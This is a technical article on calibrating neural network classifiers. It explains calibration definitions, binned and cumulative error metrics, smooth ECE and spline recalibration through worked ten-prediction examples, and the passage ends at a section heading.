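# Calibration of neural network confidence: spline recalibration, confidence penalties and error detection from softmax dispersion

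## What does it mean for a network's confidence to be calibrated?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the kind of animal in a photograph. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which give a probability for every class. A network is calibrated if its probabilities match how often those classes turn out to be correct. For example, if it gives its answer a probability of 80% on each of a thousand images, about 800 of those answers should be right.

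The idea of calibration is older than machine learning. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Classifier Calibration*, trace it to weather forecasting, where anyone can check an 80% chance of rain against how often it rained on days with that forecast. They also explain that calibration is useful in practice because it lets us choose a decision rule knowing only how bad each kind of error is. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the rule is to raise the alarm only when the probability exceeds 4/(4+1) = 0.8. If events the network rates at about 0.8 happen only 60% of the time, the same rule raises alarms it shouldn't.

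### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a network with $K$ classes produces $K$ raw scores, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into non-negative numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability, $\hat p = \max_k p_k$, is its confidence.

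Nothing in this formula ties the output to any real-world frequency. Multiplying the three logits by three leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.95. In *Calibration of Neural Networks Using Splines*, Gupta, Rahimi and colleagues (2020) discourage the word "confidence" because it has no mathematical meaning beyond "largest score". The word is still in use, and here it means only the largest score.

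### Three definitions

Write $X$ for the input, $Y$ for its true class and $p(X)$ for the vector of softmax probabilities. Full calibration asks that, for every vector $q$ the network can output and every class $k$,

$$P(Y = k \mid p(X) = q) = q_k$$

So among all inputs that receive (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), 70% belong to the first class, 20% to the second and 10% to the third. With many classes this is very hard to check, because hardly any two inputs receive the same vector. Two weaker definitions are easier to work with. Classwise calibration looks at one class at a time and ignores the rest of the vector:

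$$P(Y = k \mid p_k(X) = s) = s \quad \text{for every class } k$$

Top-class calibration looks only at the predicted class $\hat Y$ and its confidence:

$$P(Y = \hat Y \mid \hat p = c) = c$$

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) called this last version perfect calibration in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, and much of the later work on neural networks follows them. The terminology is inconsistent. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), top-class calibration is also called "confidence" or "top-label" calibration, and full calibration is also called "joint", "canonical" or "strong" calibration.

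*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a three-class example with six equally common outputs, each with a confidence of 0.6. When the network outputs (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), the true frequencies are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). When it outputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), they are (0.0, 0.7, 0.3). The errors cancel across the six outputs, so the network passes both weaker tests but fails the full one. The paper also describes why this difference between the tests could matter for a self-driving car. One classifier outputs 0.9 for "no creature" and 0.1 for "person", while another assigns the 0.1 to "animal" instead. A top-class check treats these outputs as identical, though the car might need to behave differently in each case.

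Full calibration implies both classwise and top-class calibration, but classwise calibration does not imply top-class calibration. Silva Filho and colleagues give an example with 40 inputs in which the predictions are classwise calibrated, yet only 35% of the 20 predictions with confidence 0.4 are correct. The classwise test does not detect this because it pools those predictions with others where 0.4 was the probability of the second-ranked class.

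Both of these papers also state that the three definitions coincide when there are only two classes. That is correct for full and classwise calibration, but not quite for top-class calibration as defined by the formula above. Suppose a two-class network always has confidence 0.8, predicts each class half the time, and is right 90% of the time when it predicts the first class and 70% when it predicts the second. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so it is top-class calibrated even though both of its probability vectors are wrong.

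### Calibration is not accuracy

If 50% of the inputs in a data set belong to class A, 30% to class B and 20% to class C, a classifier that outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for every input is fully calibrated, because the class frequencies among inputs with that output are exactly those numbers. It is also useless, because it predicts A every time and does not distinguish between inputs.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues show that the constant classifier above is one extreme in a range of calibrated classifiers. Grouping the inputs in any way and reporting, for each input, the true class frequencies within its group always produces a calibrated classifier. Putting all inputs into one group gives the constant classifier, while giving every distinct input its own group gives the best classifier possible. A given problem therefore typically has infinitely many calibrated classifiers, and calibration alone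 is not enough to identify which of them one has.

A more accurate network isn't necessarily better calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared a 110-layer ResNet, a deep image network, with LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of predictions, was 16.5 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for LeNet.

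### Ten predictions

A small example shows how the two goals differ. Suppose a network makes ten predictions, sorted here from most to least confident. For each row, the last two columns show what happens if the network answers only that row and those above it and abstains on the rest.

| Confidence | Outcome | Share answered | Error rate among answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
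| 0.98 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.90 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.85 | wrong | 50% | 20% |
| 0.80 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.70 | right | 70% | 14% |
| 0.65 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 0.60 | right | 90% | 22% |
| 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30% |

Mean confidence is 0.797 and accuracy is 0.70, so on these ten the network is overconfident by about ten points. (Ten predictions are far too few to establish that about a real network.)

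Calibration is separate from how well the confidences rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. The wrong answer at 0.55 is below all seven right ones, the one at 0.65 is below six, and the one at 0.85 is below four. The right answer therefore has the higher confidence in 17 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.81. A perfect ranking would have an AUROC of 1, and confidences that carry no information about errors would have one of 0.5.

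Subtracting 0.097 from every confidence lowers the mean to exactly 0.70 and removes the average overconfidence. Squaring every confidence instead lowers the mean to 0.659 and makes the network underconfident. The AUROC stays at 17/21 in both cases because it depends only on the order of the confidences, which any strictly increasing change preserves. Replacing all ten confidences with 0.70 makes the network perfectly calibrated for the top class on this sample, but lowers the AUROC to 0.5.

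The last two columns of the table describe selective classification, in which a system answers when its confidence clears some threshold and otherwise abstains, perhaps passing the case to a person. The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among answered cases against the share answered. Here it stays at zero up to 40% coverage, jumps to 20% when the mistake made at 0.85 confidence is included, and ends at the overall error rate of 30%. With a perfect ranking, it would stay at zero up to 70%. The curve also depends only on the order of the confidences, so subtracting 0.097 from each one leaves it unchanged as long as the threshold moves by the same amount. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) makes the more general point that recalibrating a score with an increasing function can shrink the part of a selective classifier's shortfall that comes from inaccurate confidence values, but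 not the part that comes from wrong ranking.

With a fixed threshold, however, the shift makes a difference. A user who accepts only answers with confidence above 0.8 gets five from the original confidences and four from the shifted ones. Where a probability threshold falls on the curve depends on calibration, while the curve's shape depends on ranking.

### Proper scoring rules and refinement

Since a constant output can be perfectly calibrated, a good measure of probabilities has to reward something besides calibration. Proper scoring rules do this. A scoring rule charges a loss $\ell(p, Y)$ for reporting the probabilities $p$ when the true class turns out to be $Y$. It is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if nothing else does as well. The two common ones are both strictly proper:

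$$\text{log loss} = -\log p_Y, \qquad \text{Brier score} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - y_k)^2$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Log loss, under the name cross-entropy, is also the standard training loss for classifiers. It looks only at the probability of the class that occurred, and a single true class with probability zero makes it infinite, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 2.

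The expected value of a proper score splits into two parts. Let $C = P(Y \mid p(X))$ be the vector of true class frequencies among inputs with the same output. Then, in the notation of Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(p(X), Y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[d(p(X), C)]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[e(C)]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

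For the Brier score, $d$ is the squared distance between the two vectors and $e(C) = \sum_k C_k(1 - C_k)$. For log loss, $d$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and $e$ is the entropy. The first term is the loss from reporting the wrong probabilities. The second is the uncertainty about the class that remains once the probabilities are correct, and it is large when the network gives the same output to inputs of different classes.

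Silva Filho and colleagues work this out on a different toy set of ten three-class inputs. Four inputs receive the prediction (0.9, 0.1, 0.0), with true frequencies of (0.75, 0.25, 0.0), and six receive (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), with true frequencies of about (0.17, 0.50, 0.33). The Brier score is 0.71, of which 0.19 is calibration error and 0.52 is refinement error. Replacing both predictions with the true frequencies would remove the calibration error but not the refinement error, because inputs from different classes would still receive the same prediction.

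Berta and colleagues prove this in general. Refinement error is the lowest expected loss that any function applied to the outputs could reach, and calibration error is how much the current loss exceeds that minimum. Recalibration therefore can't reduce refinement error. It leaves refinement error unchanged if different outputs stay different, and can raise it if it maps different outputs to the same value. In *CalArena*, a benchmark of recalibration methods, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) warn about the constant classifier, which removes nearly all the calibration error but raises refinement error to its maximum.

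The ten predictions in the table show the same trade-off. The Brier score for whether an answer is correct is $(c - 1)^2$ if the answer was right and $c^2$ if it was wrong, where $c$ is the confidence. The original confidences have an average score of 0.175, and subtracting 0.097 from each improves it to 0.166. Replacing them all with 0.70 gives 0.21, which is worse than the original score because a constant corrects the average confidence but discards the ranking.

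Refinement and AUROC are closely related, but AUROC can change when refinement does not. If we replace each confidence $c$ with $1 - c$, the ten values remain distinct, so refinement stays the same, but the AUROC falls from 0.81 to 0.19. The decomposition is also hard to estimate in practice, because each confidence in the table occurs exactly once. The observed frequency at each value is therefore either 0 or 1, and a literal calculation would give zero refinement error and attribute the entire 0.175 to calibration. Real data have the same problem, so estimating either term requires pooling nearby outputs or assuming a smooth relation between confidence and accuracy.

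### Temperature scaling

The standard method of recalibration, and the usual baseline for anything newer, is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose. It divides all the logits by one positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat p(T) = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_j / T)}$$

Dividing the logits by $T = 1$ changes nothing. A $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution, which approaches $1/K$ for every class as $T$ goes to infinity, and a $T$ below 1 sharpens it. Dividing by a positive number cannot change which logit is largest, so the predicted classes and the accuracy stay the same.

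To find $T$, one freezes the trained network and picks the value that gives the lowest log loss on a calibration set, which is labelled data held out from training. Fitting this single parameter carries little risk of overfitting and takes a fraction of a second. Berta and colleagues point out that the log loss is convex in $1/T$ but not in $T$, so bisection on $1/T$ finds the optimum more reliably than the general-purpose optimisers in most existing code. On the CIFAR-100 ResNet, temperature scaling cut the average gap from 16.5 points to 1.3.

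Suppose the ten predictions came from a two-class network, so that each confidence determines the difference between its two logits. Minimising the log loss on these ten gives $T \approx 1.35$. The confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.97, 0.85 becomes 0.78 and 0.55 becomes 0.54. Mean confidence falls from 0.797 to 0.755, less than half the way to the accuracy of 0.70. One parameter can't fit all ten predictions, and the log loss gives more weight to those with large logit differences, which here were mostly right. The AUROC is still 0.81.

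With three or more classes, however, temperature scaling can reorder the confidences of different predictions, even though it preserves the order of the classes within each prediction. Take one input with probabilities (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and another with (0.58, 0.41, 0.01). At $T = 2$ their confidences become 0.46 and 0.51, so the second input now has the higher confidence. This happens because flattening lowers the top probability more when the remaining probability is spread over several classes. No information is lost, since the original vectors can be recovered by undoing the division by $T$, and refinement error is unchanged. But the AUROC may change because the ranking by confidence has changed. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) cites small measured gains in AUROC from re-ranking during recalibration.

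Another drawback of the single parameter is that it treats all classes alike. *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to an image network trained on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. Afterwards, a statistical test at the 1% level did not reject top-class calibration (p = 0.017), which is only weak evidence that the top-class confidences were calibrated. The same test firmly rejected classwise calibration (p < 0.0001), and for one of the classes the predicted probabilities erred in the same direction in every bin.

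Like temperature scaling, spline recalibration adjusts a trained network's confidences without changing its weights, but it uses a fitted curve instead of the single parameter $T$. A confidence penalty changes the training by adding a term to the loss that discourages very peaked outputs. Error detection from softmax dispersion leaves the network and its probabilities unchanged, and flags predictions whose softmax distribution has a spread typical of mistakes.

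## How is miscalibration measured, and which measures can be trusted?

Write $r(s) = P(Y = \hat Y \mid \hat p = s)$ for the accuracy among predictions with confidence $s$. A network is top-class calibrated if $r(s) = s$ at every score, and the natural measure of how far it falls short is the average gap:

$$\text{true ECE} = \mathbb{E}\,|r(\hat p) - \hat p|$$

Nobody can observe $r$ directly, and the measures below differ mainly in how they pool predictions to get around this.

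### Reliability diagrams and binned ECE

The oldest approach is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace it to reliability tables that meteorologists compiled around 1920. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its mean confidence. Bins on the diagonal are calibrated, and bins below it are overconfident.

The binned ECE averages the vertical distances from the diagonal, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

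$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, and $\text{acc}(b)$ and $\text{conf}(b)$ are those predictions' accuracy and mean confidence. As *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) explains, the bins can have equal width or hold equal numbers of predictions.

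Take the ten predictions from the previous section and split them into two bins of five. The upper five have a mean confidence of 0.934 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.134. The lower five have a mean confidence of 0.66 and an accuracy of 0.60, a gap of 0.06. The ECE is (0.134 + 0.06)/2 = 0.097. With five bins of two, the calculation is:

| Confidences in the bin | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
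| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99, 0.98 | 0.985 | 1.0 | 0.015 |
| 0.95, 0.90 | 0.925 | 1.0 | 0.075 |
| 0.85, 0.80 | 0.825 | 0.5 | 0.325 |
| 0.70, 0.65 | 0.675 | 0.5 | 0.175 |
| 0.60, 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.5 | 0.075 |

The gaps add up to 0.665, so the ECE is 0.133, more than a third higher than with two bins for the same predictions. The first two bins are underconfident and the other three are overconfident. With two bins, the correct predictions with the highest confidence share a bin with the mistake at 0.85, and their errors partly cancel.

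Other binning schemes change the ECE further. Ten bins of one prediction each give 0.313. Bins of width 0.1 give 0.193 if confidences exactly on a boundary (0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90) go into the bin above, and 0.153 if they go into the bin below. An ECE quoted without its binning scheme is therefore hard to interpret, and ECEs from different schemes are not comparable.

### Why binned estimates are biased

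Binned estimates of calibration error are subject to two opposing biases. Binning can conceal opposite errors within a bin, which lowers the estimate, while sampling adds error to each bin's averages, which raises it. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) mentions both effects. Gupta and colleagues refer to the first when they cite results that any binning scheme underestimates the calibration error. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, refer to the second when they describe the binned ECE as biased upwards.

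The concealment would remain even with unlimited data. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) has a good example, in which a network gives half its predictions a confidence of 0.45 and the other half 0.55. The first half are right 5% of the time and the second half 95%. Every confidence is off by 0.40, so the true ECE is 0.40. But if the bins divide the scale into thirds, all the predictions fall into the middle one, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.50, and the binned ECE is zero. (Confidences below 0.5 are possible with three or more classes.)

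Sampling noise instead raises the measured error. Even if a network is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy in a bin will differ from the mean confidence by chance, and taking absolute values counts every such difference as positive error. A prediction with confidence $s$ from a calibrated network contributes $2s(1-s)$ on average when it is alone in its bin. For our ten confidences and ten bins, that averages to 0.276, so even a perfectly calibrated network would produce most of the 0.313 above.

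Larger test sets shrink this noise but don't remove it. Suppose a calibrated network makes 10,000 predictions, all with confidences near 0.8, and we put them into 15 equal bins. Each bin holds 667 predictions, and the expected gap is about $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.16/667}$, or 1.2 percentage points. That is about the size of the 1.3 points that Guo and colleagues reported for their CIFAR-100 ResNet after temperature scaling. (Many of that network's confidences may be closer to 1, where the noise is smaller, so its own floor could be lower.)

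The usual remedy is to have many predictions per bin. For a version of ECE that squares the gaps, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the bias becomes negligible in large samples if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of predictions. *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance* (2025) similarly concludes that random fluctuations in binned metrics in general vanish only as the number of predictions per bin grows. But on a fixed test set, putting more predictions in each bin requires wider bins, which conceal opposite errors, so reducing one bias tends to increase the other.

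Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, show how bad this can get. They generated some data sets that were perfectly calibrated and others that were not, and always used 16 observations per bin. The ECE came out at similar values for both kinds, however large the data set was. (They weight bins by width rather than by number of predictions, but the noise problem is the same.)

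Even the true ECE is discontinuous, meaning that a tiny change in the predictions can change it a lot. Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024) study this property in *How Flawed Is ECE?*. If the two confidences in the example above are 0.499 and 0.501 and the true accuracies are unchanged, the true ECE is 0.449, but it drops to zero if both confidences are 0.5.

### The KS error

Gupta and colleagues avoid bins by comparing cumulative sums, as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does for two probability distributions. Start from the definition of top-class calibration, $r(s) = s$, and multiply both sides by the density of predictions at $s$. The left side is then the density of correct predictions with confidence $s$, and the right side is that confidence weighted by how often it occurs. If these agree at every score, their integrals up to any score $\sigma$ agree too:

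$$\underbrace{P(Y = \hat Y,\ \hat p \le \sigma)}_{\phi_1(\sigma)} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\hat p \cdot \mathbf{1}(\hat p \le \sigma)\big]}_{\phi_2(\sigma)}$$

The KS error is the largest difference between the two sides, $\max_\sigma |\phi_1(\sigma) - \phi_2(\sigma)|$. Estimating it requires no bins or density estimate. One sorts the predictions from least to most confident, keeps running totals of correct predictions and of confidences, divides both by $n$, and takes the largest gap. The same method works for the second-ranked class, or for whether the true class is among the top few.

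| Confidence | Outcome | Cumulative confidence | Cumulative accuracy | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | wrong | 0.055 | 0.0 | 0.055 |
| 0.60 | right | 0.115 | 0.1 | 0.015 |
| 0.65 | wrong | 0.180 | 0.1 | 0.080 |
| 0.70 | right | 0.250 | 0.2 | 0.050 |
| 0.80 | right | 0.330 | 0.3 | 0.030 |
| 0.85 | wrong | 0.415 | 0.3 | 0.115 |
| 0.90 | right | 0.505 | 0.4 | 0.105 |
| 0.95 | right | 0.600 | 0.5 | 0.100 |
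| 0.98 | right | 0.698 | 0.6 | 0.098 |
| 0.99 | right | 0.797 | 0.7 | 0.097 |

The KS error is 0.115, reached at the sixth prediction. The difference then falls slightly because the four most confident answers were all correct and their confidences were a little below 1. The final difference, here 0.097, always equals the gap between mean confidence and accuracy.

When does this equal the true ECE? Let $F$ be the distribution of confidences. The difference between the two cumulative quantities is

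$$\phi_2(\sigma) - \phi_1(\sigma) = \int_0^\sigma (s - r(s))\,dF(s)$$

If the network is overconfident at every score, then $s - r(s) \ge 0$, so the integral never decreases as $\sigma$ grows and reaches its maximum at $\sigma = 1$. Because the integrand is never negative, this maximum equals $\int_0^1 |s - r(s)|\,dF(s)$, which is the true ECE. If the network is underconfident at every score, the same argument works with the signs reversed.

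In this case the KS error also equals the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, which is what a single bin containing all the predictions would give. The cumulative sums therefore add information only when the errors change sign.

When the gap between confidence and accuracy changes sign, the KS error is smaller than the true ECE. For the network with confidences of 0.45 and 0.55, the lower half of the predictions brings the absolute cumulative difference to $0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.20$, and the upper half returns it to zero. The KS error is therefore 0.20, half the true ECE. More frequent sign changes make the underestimate worse. If twenty bands of confidence each contain 5% of the predictions and are alternately overconfident and underconfident by 0.10, the true ECE is 0.10 but the KS error is only 0.005.

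Gupta and colleagues justify the one-sign assumption by noting that networks usually err in one direction, at least for the top class. I think that's reasonable for an untreated network, but much less so for a recalibrated one. Once a method has removed the general overconfidence, there is no particular reason for the remaining errors to share a sign. So the KS error is most likely to understate miscalibration after recalibration, which is when people use it to compare methods.

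### The Kuiper metric and statistical noise

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues study two cumulative measures. One is the KS error, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* confirms. The other, the Kuiper metric, is the highest value of the running difference minus its lowest, counting the starting value of zero. It equals the largest total miscalibration over any interval of scores, whereas the KS error considers only intervals that begin at the lowest score. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* uses a measure of the same form and proves that the binned ECE with $m$ bins is at most $m$ times that measure.

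For the ten predictions, the running difference never goes below zero, so the Kuiper metric is also 0.115. The two measures differ when the running difference crosses zero. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues computed both for a ResNet-18, a small image network, on the training images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On all 1.28 million images, both measures were 0.033. On the 1,300 images of one rattlesnake class, the KS error was 0.071 and the Kuiper metric was 0.108. But the Kuiper metric is never more than twice the KS error, and it has the same problem with rapidly alternating errors. In the twenty-band example, it is also 0.005.

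The main advantage of the cumulative measures is that their noise is well understood. For a perfectly calibrated network, the running difference behaves like a random walk, and its standard deviation at the end is

$$\sigma_n = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n s_i(1 - s_i)} \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt n}$$

In large samples, the KS error of a calibrated network averages about 1.25 $\sigma_n$ and the Kuiper metric about 1.60 $\sigma_n$. For our ten predictions, $\sigma_n$ is 0.117, so a calibrated network would have a KS error of very roughly 0.15, and the observed 0.115 is not evidence of miscalibration. With 10,000 predictions, the expected KS error of a calibrated network is at most about 0.6 percentage points, and it keeps shrinking as the data grow. Computing the KS error also doesn't require choosing a bin width.

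Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues conclude that binned ECEs are "unreliable and largely unusable", and *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) adopts the Kuiper metric for the same reasons. The review adds that a measure without arbitrary settings is attractive if regulators will use it to check compliance. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues' case against the ECE is strong for small samples, because the ECE varied enormously with the number of bins for each of the five ImageNet classes they examined. But on the full set of 1.28 million images it was fairly stable between 8 and 1,024 bins, and they accept that it might be a decent measure there. So I'd read "largely unusable" as applying to test sets of ordinary size.

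Cumulative measures are the better choice for detecting miscalibration. They are less useful for describing its average size, because large errors can cancel out and produce a low value.

### Smooth ECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran replace the bins with a smoothing curve. Let $y_i$ be 1 if prediction $i$ was right and 0 if not, so that $y_i - s_i$ is its error. At each point $t$ on the confidence scale, they average the errors with weights from a Gaussian kernel $K_\sigma$, which gives more weight to predictions with confidences close to $t$. They then integrate the absolute value:

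$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n K_\sigma(t, s_i)\,(y_i - s_i)\Big|\,dt$$

The kernel reflects at 0 and 1 so that no weight leaks out of the scale.

Błasiok and Nakkiran set the width $\sigma$ by a rule, so that it isn't an arbitrary choice like the number of bins. They prove that $\text{smECE}_\sigma$ never increases as $\sigma$ grows, so there is exactly one width at which $\text{smECE}_\sigma = \sigma$, and they define the smooth ECE as that value. The smoothing is therefore greater for networks that are worse calibrated.

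Their justification is a different idea of what a calibration measure should approximate. The distance to calibration is, roughly, the smallest average change to the predictions that would make them calibrated. If this distance is $D$, they prove that

$$\tfrac{1}{2} D \le \text{smECE} \le 2\sqrt{D}$$

The smooth ECE is small exactly when the network is close to a calibrated one, and it does not jump as the ECE does. Błasiok and Nakkiran note that other alternatives to binning, including the cumulative measures, lack this guarantee. But the bounds are loose. For a network at a distance of 0.01 from a calibrated one, they allow any smooth ECE between 0.005 and 0.2.

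For the ten predictions, the smooth ECE is 0.097. A smoothing width of about 0.1 blends the right answers at the top with the mistake at 0.85. The smoothed errors then show overconfidence along the whole scale, so the smooth ECE again equals the mean gap. For the network with confidences of 0.45 and 0.55, the smooth ECE is about 0.12, while the true ECE is 0.40. It is lower because moving all the predictions to 0.5 would calibrate the network, so the distance to calibration is at most 0.05.

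Whether 0.12 or 0.40 is the better description depends on how the network is used. Someone who accepts only answers with confidence above 0.8 would reject all of this network's predictions, including the half that are right 95% of the time, even though its distance to calibration is small.

Bins are also fine in some cases. Błasiok and Nakkiran mention rain forecasts issued only in multiples of 10%, for which one bin per possible forecast is a sensible choice.

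### Ranking recalibration methods by a proper score

None of the measures so far reflects whether a recalibration method preserves the ranking of the predictions, which is a weakness when comparing methods. If a method replaces all ten confidences with 0.70, the binned ECE and the smooth ECE on these ten are zero, and so is the KS error if we treat tied scores as one group. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) reports a version of this problem with real methods, where smooth ECE plots alone made it hard to compare two standard recalibration methods. It recommends plotting calibration together with sharpness, a measure of how informative the predictions remain.

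In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues propose a single number instead. They apply a recalibration function $g$ to a fixed classifier $f$ and measure how much a proper score $\ell$ improves on test data. They call this post-hoc improvement:

$$\Phi_\ell(g) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(g(f(X)), Y)]$$

The argument for it follows from the decomposition of a proper score into calibration error and refinement error. Writing Cal and Ref for the two parts, we get

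$$\Phi_\ell(g) = \big[\text{Cal}(f) - \text{Cal}(g \circ f)\big] - \big[\text{Ref}(g \circ f) - \text{Ref}(f)\big]$$

No function of the outputs can reduce refinement error, so the second bracket is never negative. Any improvement in the score must therefore come from lower calibration error, which must have fallen by at least $\Phi_\ell(g)$. Any increase in refinement error worsens the score.

The ten predictions show the difference. With the Brier score, subtracting 0.097 from every confidence gives a post-hoc improvement of about 0.009, while replacing them all with 0.70 gives one of −0.035. (This is only an illustration, since both adjustments use the same ten outcomes that they are scored on.)

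Berta and colleagues prefer the Brier score to log loss, which can be infinite. They also report the ECE with 15 bins, but only as a diagnostic. They argue that it favours recalibration methods that use bins, and they suspect that smooth estimators might similarly favour smooth methods.

I find this argument convincing for its purpose, which is to rank recalibration methods on the same trained network. It doesn't extend much further:

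- It doesn't give the calibration error of a network. An improvement of 0.01 might have removed nearly all of the error or only a small part of it.
- It can't compare networks trained in different ways. A confidence penalty changes the network itself, so refinement can move in either direction, and a better Brier score no longer implies better calibration.
- A negative value doesn't identify the cause. The calibration error may have risen, or it may have fallen by less than the refinement error rose.
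- In *CalArena* the score covers the whole probability vector. The benchmark's authors acknowledge that a ranking by top-class calibration could differ.

### Estimating one network's calibration error

The same idea also gives an estimate of the calibration error. This error equals the improvement that the best possible recalibration function would achieve, so the improvement from any other function $g$ is on average a lower bound, as long as $g$ is fitted and evaluated on separate data.

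With the Brier score, this measures squared gaps rather than the plain gaps of the ECE. Berta, Braun and colleagues found a way to get the plain gaps. For top-class confidence, their estimate comes down to

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \text{sign}\big(\hat g(s_i) - s_i\big)\,(y_i - s_i)$$

where $\hat g$ is a recalibration function fitted on other data. At a score $s$, the expected contribution is $|r(s) - s|$ if $\hat g$ moves the confidence in the right direction and $-|r(s) - s|$ if it moves it in the wrong one. The size of the move doesn't matter. If $\hat g$ lowers every confidence, the formula gives mean confidence minus accuracy, the same value that the KS error takes for a network that is overconfident everywhere. But $\hat g$ can also lower some confidences and raise others, and then opposite errors add up instead of cancelling.

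Checking an estimator like this requires knowing the true calibration error. The review of calibration metrics describes a comparison in which all the metrics gave similar rankings of the best recalibration methods, but the comparison could not establish which metric was best because the true error was unknown. Berta, Braun and colleagues instead used the outputs of real classifiers to build semi-synthetic tasks whose calibration error is known. Their estimator was among the most accurate of 17 for two-class problems and the most accurate of five for problems with more classes. This is encouraging, although they designed both the estimator and the test.

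They also prove that no unbiased estimator exists, even in the simplest setting. Their estimator underestimates miscalibration on average, whereas noise biases binned ECE upward. A value well above its sampling error is therefore good evidence of miscalibration, but a low value may just mean that $\hat g$ was a poor fit.

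## How does spline recalibration turn scores into probabilities?

To recalibrate a network's confidence, we need to estimate $r(s)$, the accuracy among predictions with confidence $s$, which we can't read directly from the data. Gupta and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the running total of correct predictions, which is easy to compute and much smoother. The slope of the curve at any point is the accuracy there.

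### Cubic splines

A cubic spline is a smooth curve made of cubic polynomials joined at points called knots. Where two polynomials meet, they have the same value, slope and second derivative. A natural spline also has a second derivative of zero at the first and last knots, so the curve stops bending at its ends.

Suppose there are $J$ knots, a distance $d$ apart, and the curve has the value $v_j$ and the second derivative $m_j$ at knot $j$. In a natural spline $m_1 = m_J = 0$, and the other second derivatives solve

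$$m_{j-1} + 4m_j + m_{j+1} = \frac{6}{d^2}\,(v_{j-1} - 2v_j + v_{j+1}), \qquad j = 2, \dots, J-1$$

The $J$ values therefore determine the whole curve. At a distance $u$ past knot $j$, its slope is

$$\frac{v_{j+1} - v_j}{d} + m_j\left(u - \frac{u^2}{2d} - \frac{d}{3}\right) + m_{j+1}\left(\frac{u^2}{2d} - \frac{d}{6}\right)$$

Both formulas are linear in the values $v_j$, so fitting the curve by least squares is an ordinary linear regression with $J$ unknowns. The fitted values then determine the slope exactly.

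### The algorithm

For the top class, the method of Gupta and colleagues has five steps:

1. Run the trained network on a calibration set of $n$ labelled examples and sort the predictions from least to most confident.
2. For each $i$, compute $h_i$, the same cumulative accuracy as in the KS error (correct answers among the first $i$ predictions, divided by $n$).
3. Fit a natural cubic spline $h(t)$ to the points $(i/n, h_i)$ by least squares, using a few evenly spaced knots. The main experiments used six.
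4. Differentiate the spline. The slope at $i/n$ is the recalibrated probability for the $i$-th prediction.
5. For a new prediction, find the calibration confidences just below and just above it by binary search, and interpolate between their slopes.

The calibration sets held 5,000 images for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 6,000 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 25,000 for ImageNet. Gupta and colleagues report that fitting the spline takes less time than passing one input through the network.

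The horizontal axis in step 3 is the fraction of the data, not the confidence. The fit therefore depends only on the order of the confidences, so cubing them all would not change it. Each of the five pieces between the six knots covers a fifth of the predictions, which makes the map more detailed where predictions are common. If 80% of a network's confidences are above 0.99, for example, all the lower ones share a single piece.

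### Why the slope is the accuracy

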